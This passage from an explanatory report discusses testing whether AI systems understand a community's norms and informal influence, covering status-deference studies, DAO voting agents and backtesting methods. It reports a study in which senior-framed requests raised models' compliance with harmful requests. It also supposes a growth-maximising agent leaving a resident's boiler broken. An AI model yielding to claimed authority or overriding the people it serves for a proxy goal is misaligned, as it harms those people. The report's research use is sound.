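If the cooperative used either model to watch for trouble between neighbours, Llama would catch nearly every case but would also raise 43 false alarms. Claude would raise far fewer false alarms but miss more than a quarter of the real cases. Which mistake is worse depends on how the system is used. A false alarm does little harm if the system only suggests that a committee member visit someone, but a lot if it issues warnings. The community should decide how much each kind of mistake matters before the test, and the tester should report precision and recall separately.

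### Whether titles sway the system

A person's official position is an unreliable guide to their influence. A system that relies too heavily on titles will overrate officeholders whom nobody listens to and overlook trusted people who hold no office, such as a local plumber. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, although both gave the models each party's status instead of having them infer it.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave models paired roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. In one experiment, one model tried to persuade the other, starting from arguments that people had used in earlier conversations. In another experiment, one model asked the other for something that models should refuse to provide. GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators agreed with it in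 83% of the persuasion cases and 80% of the request cases.

| Model | Persuasion succeeded, junior asking | Persuasion succeeded, senior asking | Complied with harmful request, junior asking | Complied with harmful request, senior asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
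| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

Persuaders in the senior role had an advantage in all twelve comparisons, but it was mostly small. GPT-5, for example, held out against about 84% of junior persuaders and 82% of senior ones. These results can't show whether the listener was deferring to rank, because the researchers fixed only the opening arguments. A model playing a principal may have argued more forcefully than one playing a teacher.

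According to Rambler's *Учёные выяснили, что ИИ научились перенимать социальные привычки*, a Russian news report on the study, telling the models to ignore the roles considerably reduced the effect of authority in the GPT models but made almost no difference to the smaller and openly published models. A community could try the same instruction but should test whether it works on the system it plans to use.

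*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis, reports some much larger effects. Two models each rated the same film review from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then read a description of its partner and the partner's rating, and could change its own rating. Barkett counted how often a model moved towards its partner's rating.

| Pair | Description given | GPT-4.1-nano moved | Partner moved |
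|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | One senior, partner junior | 24% | 59% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equals | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1-nano senior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equals | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1-nano junior | 77% | 74% |

Barkett concludes that a difference in ability matters more than a difference in status, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, moved towards its partner's rating far more often than a copy of GPT-4.1-nano did in the same position. But GPT-4.1-nano also moved far more often when its partner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and deference to ability doesn't easily explain that. A more likely reason is that different models disagree more often to begin with. Two copies of one model will often give the same rating, and then neither can move towards the other.

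The effect of status is easier to interpret when the two models stay the same. When Barkett described GPT-4.1-nano as the senior partner instead of an equal, it moved towards GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating half as often, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour hardly changed. If this holds for stronger models, a cooperative that introduces its system as a "senior expert adviser" may make it less responsive to residents' views. Both of Barkett's models are small and outdated, and the thesis gives 50 trials per condition in its method but about 500 in its results, so a community should check this for itself.

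### Office politics by e-mail

In his 1988 book *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall described the unwritten rules that govern managers in large companies. A manager who discovers a serious problem mentions it informally to colleagues rather than reporting it directly to her boss, who would look negligent for having missed it. She does this so that the right people know by the time somebody has to decide, which requires her to know who those people are.

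*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which takes its name from Jackall's title, studies how well models handle such situations. The player in its game is a human resources officer who must resolve five problems by e-mail. In one, a new employee wants a private office that company policy reserves for managers, and the player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the recipients and judged whether each e-mail had achieved its goal.

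People passed 23.5% of the time, about the same as three older or smaller models, which scored between 22% and 28%. Qwen 3 passed 48% of the time and Kimi K2 54%. E-mails drafted by a person and rewritten by a model often did better than e-mails written by either alone. For the request about the office, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time on their own and nearly 100% when they started from a human draft.

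All these results depend on GPT-4o's judgments of the e-mails, since no human recipient judged whether they worked. Nguyen and colleagues found that other models judged the e-mails differently. Weaker models favoured e-mails that refused the employee the office while reminding him of his higher salary, but stronger models rejected them, and the researchers considered them tactless. Agreement between the most advanced models reached only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A community that tests a system's tact should therefore have its own members mark the answers.

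The game also gives the player most of the information that Jackall's managers had to find out. In one scenario, the company has laid off a young engineer whose father, a major investor, wants him rehired. The engineer's former manager fears for her reputation if he fails again. The player learns all this from the brief and only has to write to the engineer. In another scenario, the player does have to find out why a senior engineer is unhappy, but this concerns one man's feelings rather than who has influence over whom.

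A direct test would give a model an organisation's records, ask it who must be consulted, who can block a decision and who will resent being left out, and compare its answers with the members' answers. Rai, Vijjini, Barkett, Nguyen and their colleagues ran no such test. Their studies give reasons to look for particular faults, such as expecting too much punishment or giving too much weight to titles, but do not show whether current models can identify the people who matter to a decision.

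### How researchers measure informal influence among people

Researchers have measured this ability in people for decades. David Krackhardt, an organisational researcher, asked each employee of a firm whom they went to for advice at work, and whom they thought every other employee went to. The first set of answers maps the actual advice network, and the second shows how each employee pictures it. An employee's accuracy is measured by how closely their picture matches the actual network.

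In 1990 Krackhardt reported results from a firm of 36 people that sold and installed information systems. Employees who knew more accurately who went to whom for advice had a reputation among their colleagues for being more powerful. It is unclear which caused which. Knowing who listens to whom may help people gain influence, but influential people may also hear more. Kilduff and Krackhardt, who had argued that people's perceptions of networks are systematically biased, take up the question for friendship as well as advice in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* (2010).

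Krackhardt and Hanson (1993) write in *Informal Networks* that managers can usually diagram the links among the five or six people closest to them, but that their assumptions about the rest of the staff are usually wrong. In one of their cases, which uses invented names, David Leers, the chief executive of a computer company, thought he knew his employees well after 15 years. He chose Tom Harris to lead a planning group because Harris was experienced and respected by his colleagues. The group was deadlocked within two months.

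A survey showed why. Many employees went to Harris for technical advice, but only one trusted him by the survey's measure, which covered sharing delicate information and backing one another in a crisis. Leers appointed a widely trusted colleague, Bill Benson, to lead the group alongside Harris, and it was making progress within weeks. Leers had also thought that Jim Calder, the head of his design division, was near the centre of the trust network, but the survey put Calder at its edge. Calder himself saw almost no trust among his staff. These are consultants' accounts of their own successes, and nothing shows what would have happened otherwise, but they illustrate why a tester should ask about advice and trust separately.

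In the survey, employees answer questions such as whom they go to for help at least once a week, and whom they would recruit to support an unpopular proposal. Krackhardt and Hanson advise trying the questions on a small group first, because in some companies people find questions about friendship intrusive. They also discount any link that only one of the two people reports. In one bank branch, many tellers said they talked to their supervisor about work every day, but she reported such conversations with only half of them.

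Some relationships are much harder to see than others. Slides from the University of Kentucky (2013) report how accurately 39 people perceived the ties between others in their group, excluding each person's own ties. The average score was 0.18 for trust at work, 0.14 for friendship, 0.09 for distrust at work and 0.04 for dislike. People have good reason to hide dislike, and rare ties are harder to guess correctly. A system that poorly predicts who will take offence may therefore be no worse than the residents.

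### A test without the organisation chart

These methods can be adapted into a test for an AI system. The tester collects minutes and messages from a period of several months, with the consent of the people who wrote them. She removes job titles and e-mail signatures and withholds the organisation chart. Then she describes a real decision that the community is about to make and asks the system three questions:

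- Whom will members consult before they make up their minds?
- Who could stop the decision?
- Who would resent it if nobody asked them?

An outsider asks the members the same questions in private and promises not to show anyone's answers to their neighbours. Removing titles doesn't remove every sign of rank. Vijjini and colleagues cite experiments with people in which leaders said "we" more and "I" less than others did. Minutes also usually show who opened the meeting. A system may use such clues, but the tester should check that it doesn't rely on them alone.

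Suppose the cooperative tries this with the plan to close the laundry room, and five people matter to the plan. The table shows how many of the other four named each person in answer to the first two questions, and what each person said about themselves in answer to the third.

| Person | Position, hidden from the system | Would consult them | Say they could stop it | Would mind not being asked |
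|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Chair | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | No |
| Owen | Treasurer, who signs the payments | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | No |
| Maja | Secretary | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | No |
| Karl | None, a retired plumber | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| Ines | None, but the pipe runs behind her kitchen wall | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Yes |

If the tester counts only names given by at least three people, the answers are that members consult Maja and Karl, and that Owen and Karl can stop the plan. Owen can stop it because of his office. Karl can because his neighbours trust him and would vote against the work if he called it unnecessary. (Where votes depend on how many digital tokens each member holds, a large holder could block a plan without anyone's trust.) Karl and Ines would resent being left out, though nobody consults Ines and she cannot stop anything.

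The system answers that members will consult Ruth and Karl, that Ruth and Owen could stop the plan, and that Karl would resent being left out. It has found three of the six correct answers and added two wrong ones. Both wrong answers are Ruth, who speaks most in the minutes because she chairs the meetings. The most serious omission may be Ines, because the committee needs to open her wall and could get the plan approved without her, only to discover that she feels insulted.

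The tester can also ask the system to draw the whole advice network. Five people have 20 possible links, counting each direction separately, because Ruth may consult Karl without Karl consulting Ruth. Suppose the two people involved confirm the link in eight of these cases, and the system also draws eight links, four of them correct.

| Map | Correct about links and gaps | Correlation with the confirmed map |
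|---|---|---|
| The system's | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0.17 |
| Blank, so that nobody consults anybody | 12 of 20 (60%) | none |
| Everyone consults the chair, and nobody else | 10 of 20 (50%) | −0.15 |

The system's 60% is not evidence of knowledge, because a blank page would get the same score. The correlation of 0.17 is more informative and may reflect a little knowledge, but with only five people it could easily be chance. To judge whether 0.17 is good, the tester needs to compare it with scores for each resident's own map of who consults whom. Before scoring each map, she should leave out that resident's own links, as the University of Kentucky researchers did, because residents know these first-hand and the system has no links of its own.

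She can then repeat the test with the titles restored, and once more with Ruth's and Maja's titles swapped. The messages are the same each time, so the system should still expect people to consult Maja and Karl. If it names whoever has the title of chair, it is relying on the chart and ignoring the messages. Swapping Owen's title would be a less useful check, because the treasurer does sign the payments, so a sensible system would change its answer about who can stop the plan.

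The survey should ask members whether they would be offended themselves and who else would be, because some people won't admit to it. If three neighbours say that Ruth would be hurt and she says she wouldn't, the tester should leave her out of the scored answers to that question. The same applies to Karl and Ines, since their neighbours may know more about their feelings than the two are willing to write down.

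Finally, a record of meetings and messages is a poor source on people who rarely speak up or write. Ines may not appear in it at all, in which case no system could infer her resentment from it. The tester can ask the system whom else it would want to know about before the committee decides, and give it credit for asking whose flats the pipe runs through.

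## Testing against a community's past decisions

In a backtest, an AI system decides cases that a community has already decided, and testers compare its decisions with the community's. Investors test trading rules on old prices in the same way. The method appeals to people about to delegate decisions because the community's decisions are already available for comparison and the system does the same job in the test as it would afterwards. Because a committee's past decisions reflect its written rules, its norms and its members' influence over one another, a system that reproduced them would also seem to understand all three.

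A system may reproduce a community's past decisions without grasping the norms behind them. Suppose a housing cooperative's repair committee approved 184 of its last 200 applications. A program that approved every application would match 92% of the committee's decisions without reading any of them. The tester therefore needs to know the base rate, which is how often each outcome occurs.

### An AI voter for online organisations

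*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports a backtest on 3,383 proposals from eight decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO propose changes and vote on them online, usually with votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, and software can carry out approved changes automatically. DAOs suit a backtest because their proposals, votes and outcomes are public. All eight DAOs work in online finance, and about half the proposals came from two of them, Balancer and Aura.

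The researchers built an agent, a system that gathers information with software tools before it decides, around OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each proposal, the agent could draw on:

- the text and the available options;
- the forum discussion, with scores for how favourable it was;
- similar past proposals and what happened to the token's price afterwards;
- the votes cast so far and how the lead had changed;
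- market data from three days before to three days after.

It then chose one option and wrote a justification. It was told to pick the option that would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, treating the state of the vote as only one piece of information. It was not told to predict the result or to decide as the members would. A community may hold values that limit its growth, and an agent with these instructions should vote against them. In the cooperative, an agent told to maximise the value of the building might well leave one flat's boiler broken until spring.

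The agent's choice matched the final outcome on 92.5% of proposals, compared with 76.6% for the average voter. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, goes further, saying the results suggest that current models can already approximate the median voter.

### Where the 92.5% comes from

Capponi and colleagues group the proposals by number of options and by whether they involved changing the organisation's software or settings. Multiplying the number of proposals in each category by the category's score gives the number of matches in it.

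| Category | Proposals | Voters matched outcome | Agent matched outcome | Agent's matches | Share of all its matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% | 2,530 | 81% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% | 254 | 8% |
| Several options, change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% | 321 | 10% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% | 25 | 1% |
| All | 3,382 | 88.1% | 92.5% | 3,130 | 100% |

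About four fifths of the matches come from the first category. On the other 829 proposals, the agent matched 72% of outcomes and voters matched 69%. In the smallest category, the agent did worse than the voters.

Most of these votes were lopsided, with the winning option getting at least 98% of the voting power in three quarters of the proposals. High approval is common in DAOs. Arbitrum, one of the eight DAOs, put 19 proposals to a formal vote on the platform Tally in 2025, and Tally reports that 17 passed. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found an average approval rate of about 96.8% in a different group of DAOs.

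The obvious comparison is a rule that always votes for change, but Capponi and colleagues do not report its score. Their use of "change" is also ambiguous. According to one note, it describes what a proposal calls for, but the title of another table suggests that it describes what members decided. If it describes the decision, the rule would have matched 86.5% of the two-option votes, compared with 94.3% for the agent, which would be modest evidence of skill. If it describes the proposal, the rule's score can't be calculated from the published figures, and the rule might have beaten the agent.

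The comparison with human voters also depends on the averaging method. The 76.6% figure gives equal weight to every voter who took part in at least five votes. Weighting the four categories by size gives 88.1%, as in the table. On the researchers' own overall measure of alignment, the agent leads by only 91.2% to 90.8%.

None of these comparisons shows that the agent understands the community better than its members do. As with the American ratings of everyday behaviour, people were giving their own opinions rather than predicting the outcome. When a proposal passes by 60 votes to 40, 40% of the voters disagree with the outcome, however well they know the community.

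Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the agent's choices were good for the organisations. On two-option proposals for change, the token's price rose after 45.9% of the decisions the agent endorsed and after 45.7% of the decisions members made. These figures could hardly have differed much, because the agent and the members made almost the same decisions. A price change over a few days is also a poor measure of long-term growth.

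### Two smaller backtests

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, publish enough detail to compare an AI system with simple rules. They tested their system on 102 past decisions by the organisation PowerDAO, which had accepted 70 proposals and rejected 32. A model scored how well "yes" and "no" would each serve criteria such as feasibility or fit with the organisation's mission. The system then multiplied each score by its criterion's weight, added up the results for each option and chose the one with the higher total.

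The researchers tried three OpenAI models and counted a wrongly accepted proposal as ten times as bad as a wrongly rejected one. The last two rows of the table add rules that don't use a model.

| Decision-maker | Matched | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-mini | 66.7% | 20 | 14 | 214 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.9% | 8 | 38 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 3 | 46 | 76 |
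| Always accept | 68.6% | 32 | 0 | 320 |
| Always reject | 31.4% | 0 | 70 | 70 |

No model matched as many decisions as the rule that always accepts. Jansen and Verdot suggest that GPT-5 may still be preferable where wrong acceptances are especially harmful, since it had the lowest cost of the three. But rejecting every proposal would have had an even lower cost by the same formula.

The models did better than guessing, though. GPT-5 rejected 29 of the 32 proposals that members rejected and accepted 24 of the 70 they accepted. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 62%, compared with 59% for GPT-4-mini and 50% for always accepting or always rejecting. GPT-5 may therefore have been slightly better than GPT-4-mini at telling good proposals from bad ones but much too strict, although a three-point gap could easily be chance.

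*Intelligent Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports a 97% match on 65 proposals from KlimaDAO, an organisation that deals in carbon credits. It doesn't compare this figure with the score from approving every proposal. The system's instructions also included the result of the previous vote, which might reveal how often members approve proposals.

### The close votes

Capponi and colleagues tested their agent separately on 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power. It matched 54.2% of the outcomes. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result:

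0.542 ± 1.96 × √(0.542 × 0.458 ÷ 156) = 0.542 ± 0.078

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 62%. That range is too low for the agent to be doing nearly as well on hard cases as on easy ones, but it includes both 50% and 60%, so the agent may have some skill or may do no better than a coin toss. Thirty-eight of the proposals had more than two options, so random choices would match somewhat less than 50% of the decisions overall. If each of those proposals had three options, the figure would be about 46%, which is at the bottom of the range.

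The sample may include some decisions that were not close. The options that the agent chose had 45.3% of the voting power on average, while the winning options had 37.4%. This could not happen if the option with the most support always won, so in some cases the recorded outcome must have had less support than another option. Turnout rules could explain this. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) notes that Uniswap, another of the eight DAOs, requires at least 4% of the voting supply to take part. If 95% of voters supported a proposal but it failed for lack of turnout, it would count as contested in this sample, although members had hardly disagreed.

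Capponi and colleagues read the results more favourably. In the contested cases, an average of 66.8% of individual voters made the same choice as the agent. Capponi and colleagues suggest that when large token holders are split, the agent stays closer to the majority of people than to the majority of tokens. This is plausible, and it matters because so few people hold most of the power. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found that large token holders control 76.2% of the voting power in DAO decisions. An agent that predicted every outcome might understand those few holders very well and the other members hardly at all. A community that regards all its members as equals should therefore score a system against the number of people on each side, not the number of tokens.

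Capponi and colleagues also conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in hard cases. They give no figure for how often voters matched the outcome on the 156 contested proposals, so this conclusion lacks support.

### Answers that the system has already seen

A system can also do well in a backtest because it can see the answer. The DAO-AI agent could see how often each option had led during each quarter of the voting period. An agent that chose whichever option was leading near the end would match nearly every outcome.

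To check whether the agent relied on the running tally, Capponi and colleagues had it decide again with only the information available before voting began. It matched 91.7% of outcomes, compared with 92.5% when it could see the votes. With the votes visible, it chose differently on 134 proposals and matched about 26 more outcomes overall. So the agent didn't need the tally for most of its score. But an agent that approves nearly everything would also make much the same choices with or without the tally. The researchers don't give the agent's pre-vote score on contested proposals, where seeing the tally would help most.

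The check also can't rule out that the model read about the outcomes during training. Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that a model trained in 2024 may contain information about how share prices moved from 2018 to 2020. They developed a way to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes and tested it on five models that traded shares in five very large companies. Average simulated returns fell by 67.1% for the model it affected most.

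*DatedGPT* (2026) reports smaller effects. It compares models trained only on text written before a given date with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised one model's score on a measure of predictive performance from 28.3 to 33.0, about 17%, but another model, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain. Because the effect varies between models, a tester can't correct for look-ahead bias by subtracting a standard amount.

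*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a simple check in which the tester gives the model a company's name and a date, with no news or accounts, and asks which way the share price moved. A model that had no training data about that date should decline to answer, so a confident answer suggests that it remembers the outcome. For a DAO, the tester could give only the organisation's name and the proposal's number and date, and ask whether it passed. The test should include many rejected proposals, because otherwise a model that always guesses "passed" would seem to remember most of the results.

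*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems, describes another safeguard, which is to withhold names and dates. This works less well for a community, because a decision may depend on who the people are. If the tester deletes the retired plumber's name from the cooperative's minutes, the system cannot learn that residents trust him. She should instead give each person an invented name and use it throughout.

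The cooperative's minutes have probably never been online, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. But later minutes can reveal earlier decisions. If the June minutes record thanks to the committee for the new pipe, a system given those minutes can work out how the March vote went. For each case, the tester should supply only documents that existed before the decision.

### Training a model to stand in for one person

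The backtests above test whether a system can match a whole community's decision. Another approach is to represent each member separately and have these representatives follow the community's own procedure. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025).

Jarrett and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom discussed political questions, such as whether to tax large fortunes. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement meant to win everyone's agreement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett's team trained models to write the criticism in a person's place.

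The researchers trained two models, one about thirty times larger than the other, on criticisms by 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others. No person or question appeared in both groups, so the models couldn't succeed by memorizing individuals. For each new person, a model received the draft, that person's opinion on the question, and what they had written about other questions. Models given someone's age, region, income and voting history, but not their other opinions, did much worse, and adding these details to the other opinions made almost no difference.

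Measuring fidelity is difficult because two people can make the same objection in different words. Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative doesn't have to copy a person's wording. It is a good one if the procedure leads to results that are equally good for the participants whether the person or the representative takes part. They used three measures:

- how probable the model found the words that the person had actually written;
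- how a much larger language model judged the model's criticism, and the revised statement that followed from it, against the real ones;
- how far replacing the real criticisms changed participants' predicted agreement with the revised statement.

Training improved results on all three, and the larger model generally did better. Trained models lowered predicted agreement little or not at all when they replaced one person or a whole group, while untrained models lowered it significantly.

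One published example shows the difference model size can make. A participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model made the same point. The smaller one left out the objection and wrote that it agreed with the statement, which it thought captured the nuances well.

The results have two limits. The models already had each person's opinion on the question and only had to apply it to a draft, so they didn't have to infer an unstated view. Also, a model predicted whether participants would accept the criticisms as their own, and nobody asked the participants themselves. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the most solid test. They intend such representatives for simulations and do not recommend them as substitutes for people who are accountable for decisions.

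Judging representatives by outcomes can also hide failures. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced just one person in a group, even the untrained models made little difference to the larger model's judgement of the final statement, apparently because the mediator tends to ignore unusual criticisms. Votes can hide failures too. If the cooperative approves a plan by 45 households to 15, replacing any one resident with a coin toss doesn't change the outcome, so a poor representative of a single dissenter would look perfect. Jarrett and colleagues' formal definition guards against this by requiring a representative to do well under every procedure in a chosen set, but their experiment tested only one procedure.

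### Why a community is harder to represent than a person

A person can read what a representative wrote and reject it, but no single member can do this for a community, because its decision comes from a procedure and depends on who turns up, who speaks first and who feels entitled to object. A system could correctly predict what all 60 households think of the laundry-room plan and still get the outcome wrong because it didn't know that ten of them would go along with the plumber's view.

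Errors about individuals can also add up. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to tell a representative about themselves. The representative fills in whatever they leave out from its picture of people in general. On average, the preference that it expresses is:

λ × the person's real preference + (1 − λ) × the general average

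Here λ runs from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. Suppose residents rate from 0 to 100 how much the cooperative should save for emergencies, the general average is 50, and λ is 0.6. For a resident whose real answer is 80, the formula gives 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50, or 68.

If another resident's real answer is 20, her representative gives 32. The two errors cancel, so the average is still 50, but the residents seem less divided than they are. Chen and colleagues find that representatives come especially close to the decisions people would make themselves when those people's preferences conflict. But if every resident's real answer is 80, every representative gives 68, and adding more residents doesn't reduce the error. The system does worst when the whole community differs from the general population in the same direction, which is when the community's own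 norms matter most.

In Chen and colleagues' model, people who want the same thing tell their representatives less, because each can rely on the other to explain it. People who disagree reveal more, to stop the decision from going against them. If residents behave this way, a system will learn a lot about their disagreements and little about what they all take for granted. The model has only two people and reduces each preference to one number, so it doesn't show that this problem occurs in real communities, but it is a reason to test for it.

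### How many contested cases a test needs

A better backtest would score only contested cases, since a rule that always approves can get most uncontested ones right. The tester should define "contested" beforehand, for example as a vote in which each side had the support of at least 40% of the people who voted. This excludes proposals that failed only for lack of turnout.

The number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose a coin toss would be right half the time, and the tester wants to recognise a system that is right 60% of the time. She accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The standard formula gives:

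((1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 194 cases

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from those two chances, 0.50 and 0.49 measure how much single answers vary at each rate, and 0.10 is the difference between the rates. Larger differences take far fewer cases to detect:

| System's true rate on contested cases | Cases needed to separate it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
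| 80% | 20 |

A test using the 156 cases in the DAO-AI study would fail to detect a system with a true rate of 60% about three times in ten. Fewer than one in twenty proposals in that study were contested, so collecting 194 contested cases would take about 4,200 proposals. If the cooperative decides 40 applications a year and four of them are contested, it would need 48 years to collect 194 contested cases.

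Few systems are likely to predict 80% of outcomes correctly, because a close vote may depend on who was too ill to attend. Members should predict some of the same outcomes, to give a human ceiling like the one for ratings. If members get 65% right, a system that gets 60% is doing quite well.

Testing only contested cases excludes many decisions that were one-sided because a norm settled them. The tester can recover some of these by adding proposals that the bylaws allowed but members overwhelmingly rejected. A system that approves everything gets all of these wrong. The tester should report these results separately from those for close votes, since these cases test knowledge of firm norms rather than the ability to predict who will win an argument.

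She should also prefer decisions made after the model's training data ends. Decisions the community hasn't made yet are the safest. The system records its answer before the discussion starts, and an outsider keeps the answer sealed until the vote is over so that it can't influence anyone. This rules out look-ahead bias but is slow.

### Pairs of cases that differ in one social fact

A small community can get more cases by inventing them and having members decide them by private ballot. Pairs are particularly useful. The two cases in a pair are identical except for one fact about the people involved, and the bylaws treat them the same. In some pairs, that fact should change the decision, and in others it should not. The cooperative could use pairs like these:

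| First case | Fact changed in the second case | Should the decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two households need new window frames. The one that applied first has never used the repair fund. | It used the fund last year. | Yes, the other household now goes first. |
| A resident objects to an award at the general meeting after speaking to the applicant. | She has not spoken to him. | Yes, the meeting now rejects her objection. |
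| Two households have no heating. The one that applied first has never used the fund. | It used the fund last year. | No, because the norm exempts heating. |
| A household applies for a new lock on a Sunday. | It applies on a Tuesday. | No, because the day is only a habit. |

The system gets a point only if it decides both cases correctly. It should see them in separate sessions so that it can't spot the difference by comparing them. A system that guesses at random on each two-way decision would get about 10 of 40 pairs right and rarely more than 15. One that ignores the social facts gives the same answer to both cases, so it fails every pair where the decision should change. One that treats every such fact as important fails the pairs where the decision should stay the same. The tester should therefore report scores for the two kinds of pair separately. Capponi and colleagues' plans for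 future work include altered cases designed to trip up their agent and standard sets of contested proposals.

If the ballots split evenly on a pair, the tester should drop it from the score.

### Having members judge the reasons blind

A system can also make the right decision for a reason that no member would accept. In the KlimaDAO backtest, 97% of the recommendations matched past decisions, but *Intelligent Decentralized Governance* reports errors in 21 of the 65 explanations (32%). If both figures describe the same outputs, at least 19 correct recommendations came with a faulty explanation. Most of the errors were small numerical slips, such as 11.5 million instead of 11.25 million. Two people also rated how clear the explanations were, but a clear explanation can still give reasons that are foreign to the community.

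In the cooperative, the tester could ask the system and several residents to explain their decisions on the same 20 cases. An outsider would rewrite the explanations in a similar style and length, shuffle them and remove the names. Other residents would then judge whether someone who knew the building might give each reason. Suppose the system correctly puts the second household's window frames first but gives their age as the reason. Residents would probably reject this, since age has nothing to do with the decision. If they accept 85% of their neighbours' reasons but only 50% of the system's, much of its accuracy on these cases may not carry over to new ones.

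The paired cases can help show whether the reason a system gives is the one behind its decision. If the system says that recent use of the fund was decisive, removing that fact should change its decision.

### Proposals that nobody dared to make

A record of decisions contains only proposals that somebody was willing to make, and KlimaDAO filters these further. Its members discuss an idea on a forum, then hold an informal poll known as a temperature check, and put the idea to a binding vote only if it does well in the poll. *Blockchain Governance* describes similar polls at the four DAOs it examines. Most ideas that members would hate therefore never reach a recorded vote, and those that violate the strongest norms may never reach the forum.

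A backtest on a community's past decisions can't show how a system would treat proposals that residents are too embarrassed to make. A system that had learned from 184 approvals in 200 applications might approve a plan to leave one flat's boiler broken until spring, or even suggest it, since it wouldn't feel that embarrassment.

The tester can collect such cases by asking residents in private for proposals that the bylaws allow but that would appal their neighbours. She should add unusual but harmless proposals, such as painting the lift yellow, because otherwise a system that rejects everything unfamiliar would pass. Residents then vote on all the proposals by private ballot and guess how the others will vote.

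Some of the unspoken proposals may be popular, because residents can misjudge one another as the students did over drinking. Perhaps 40 of the 60 households would gladly stop pinning up copies of their forms, but the record can't show this if nobody has ever called a vote on it.

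## Whether passing the tests amounts to understanding

Suppose an AI system predicts the residents' ratings, learns the laundry-room rule from a record, names the people who would feel slighted and decides contested cases as well as a typical member does. Some philosophers and sociologists would still deny that it understands the cooperative's norms. They think people learn such norms by living among others, and that a system trained on text can only imitate the results. If they are right, a system could pass every test and then fail when something unfamiliar happens.

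### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say how. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this observation to argue against AI. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) is the usual source for the claim that rules cannot capture human know-how, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces the present dispute back to that book. According to Dreyfus, a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave her, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation. He thought this kind of skill depended on having a body.

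Dreyfus was criticising programs built from hand-written rules, so his objection applies less directly to language models, which pick up patterns from examples. His best-known prediction, that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster, also failed. As Collins (2024) recalls in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Dreyfus argued that grandmasters see the board as a whole and that computers could not search far enough ahead to make up for that. Computers turned out to need to search only a little further. A machine can therefore match a human skill by entirely different means, at least in a game with fixed rules.

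Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, makes a different argument. Psychologists and philosophers tend to treat expertise as something that individuals possess, as Collins (2011), in *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, observes. He thinks it belongs mainly to groups, and that individuals draw on it by becoming members. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so yet. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy component on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the component upside down above the electrode, as that group did, which kept one wire short. The explanation became widely known only later.
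- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society and changes with it. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting has to suit the occasion, and the wrong one may seem hostile or mad.

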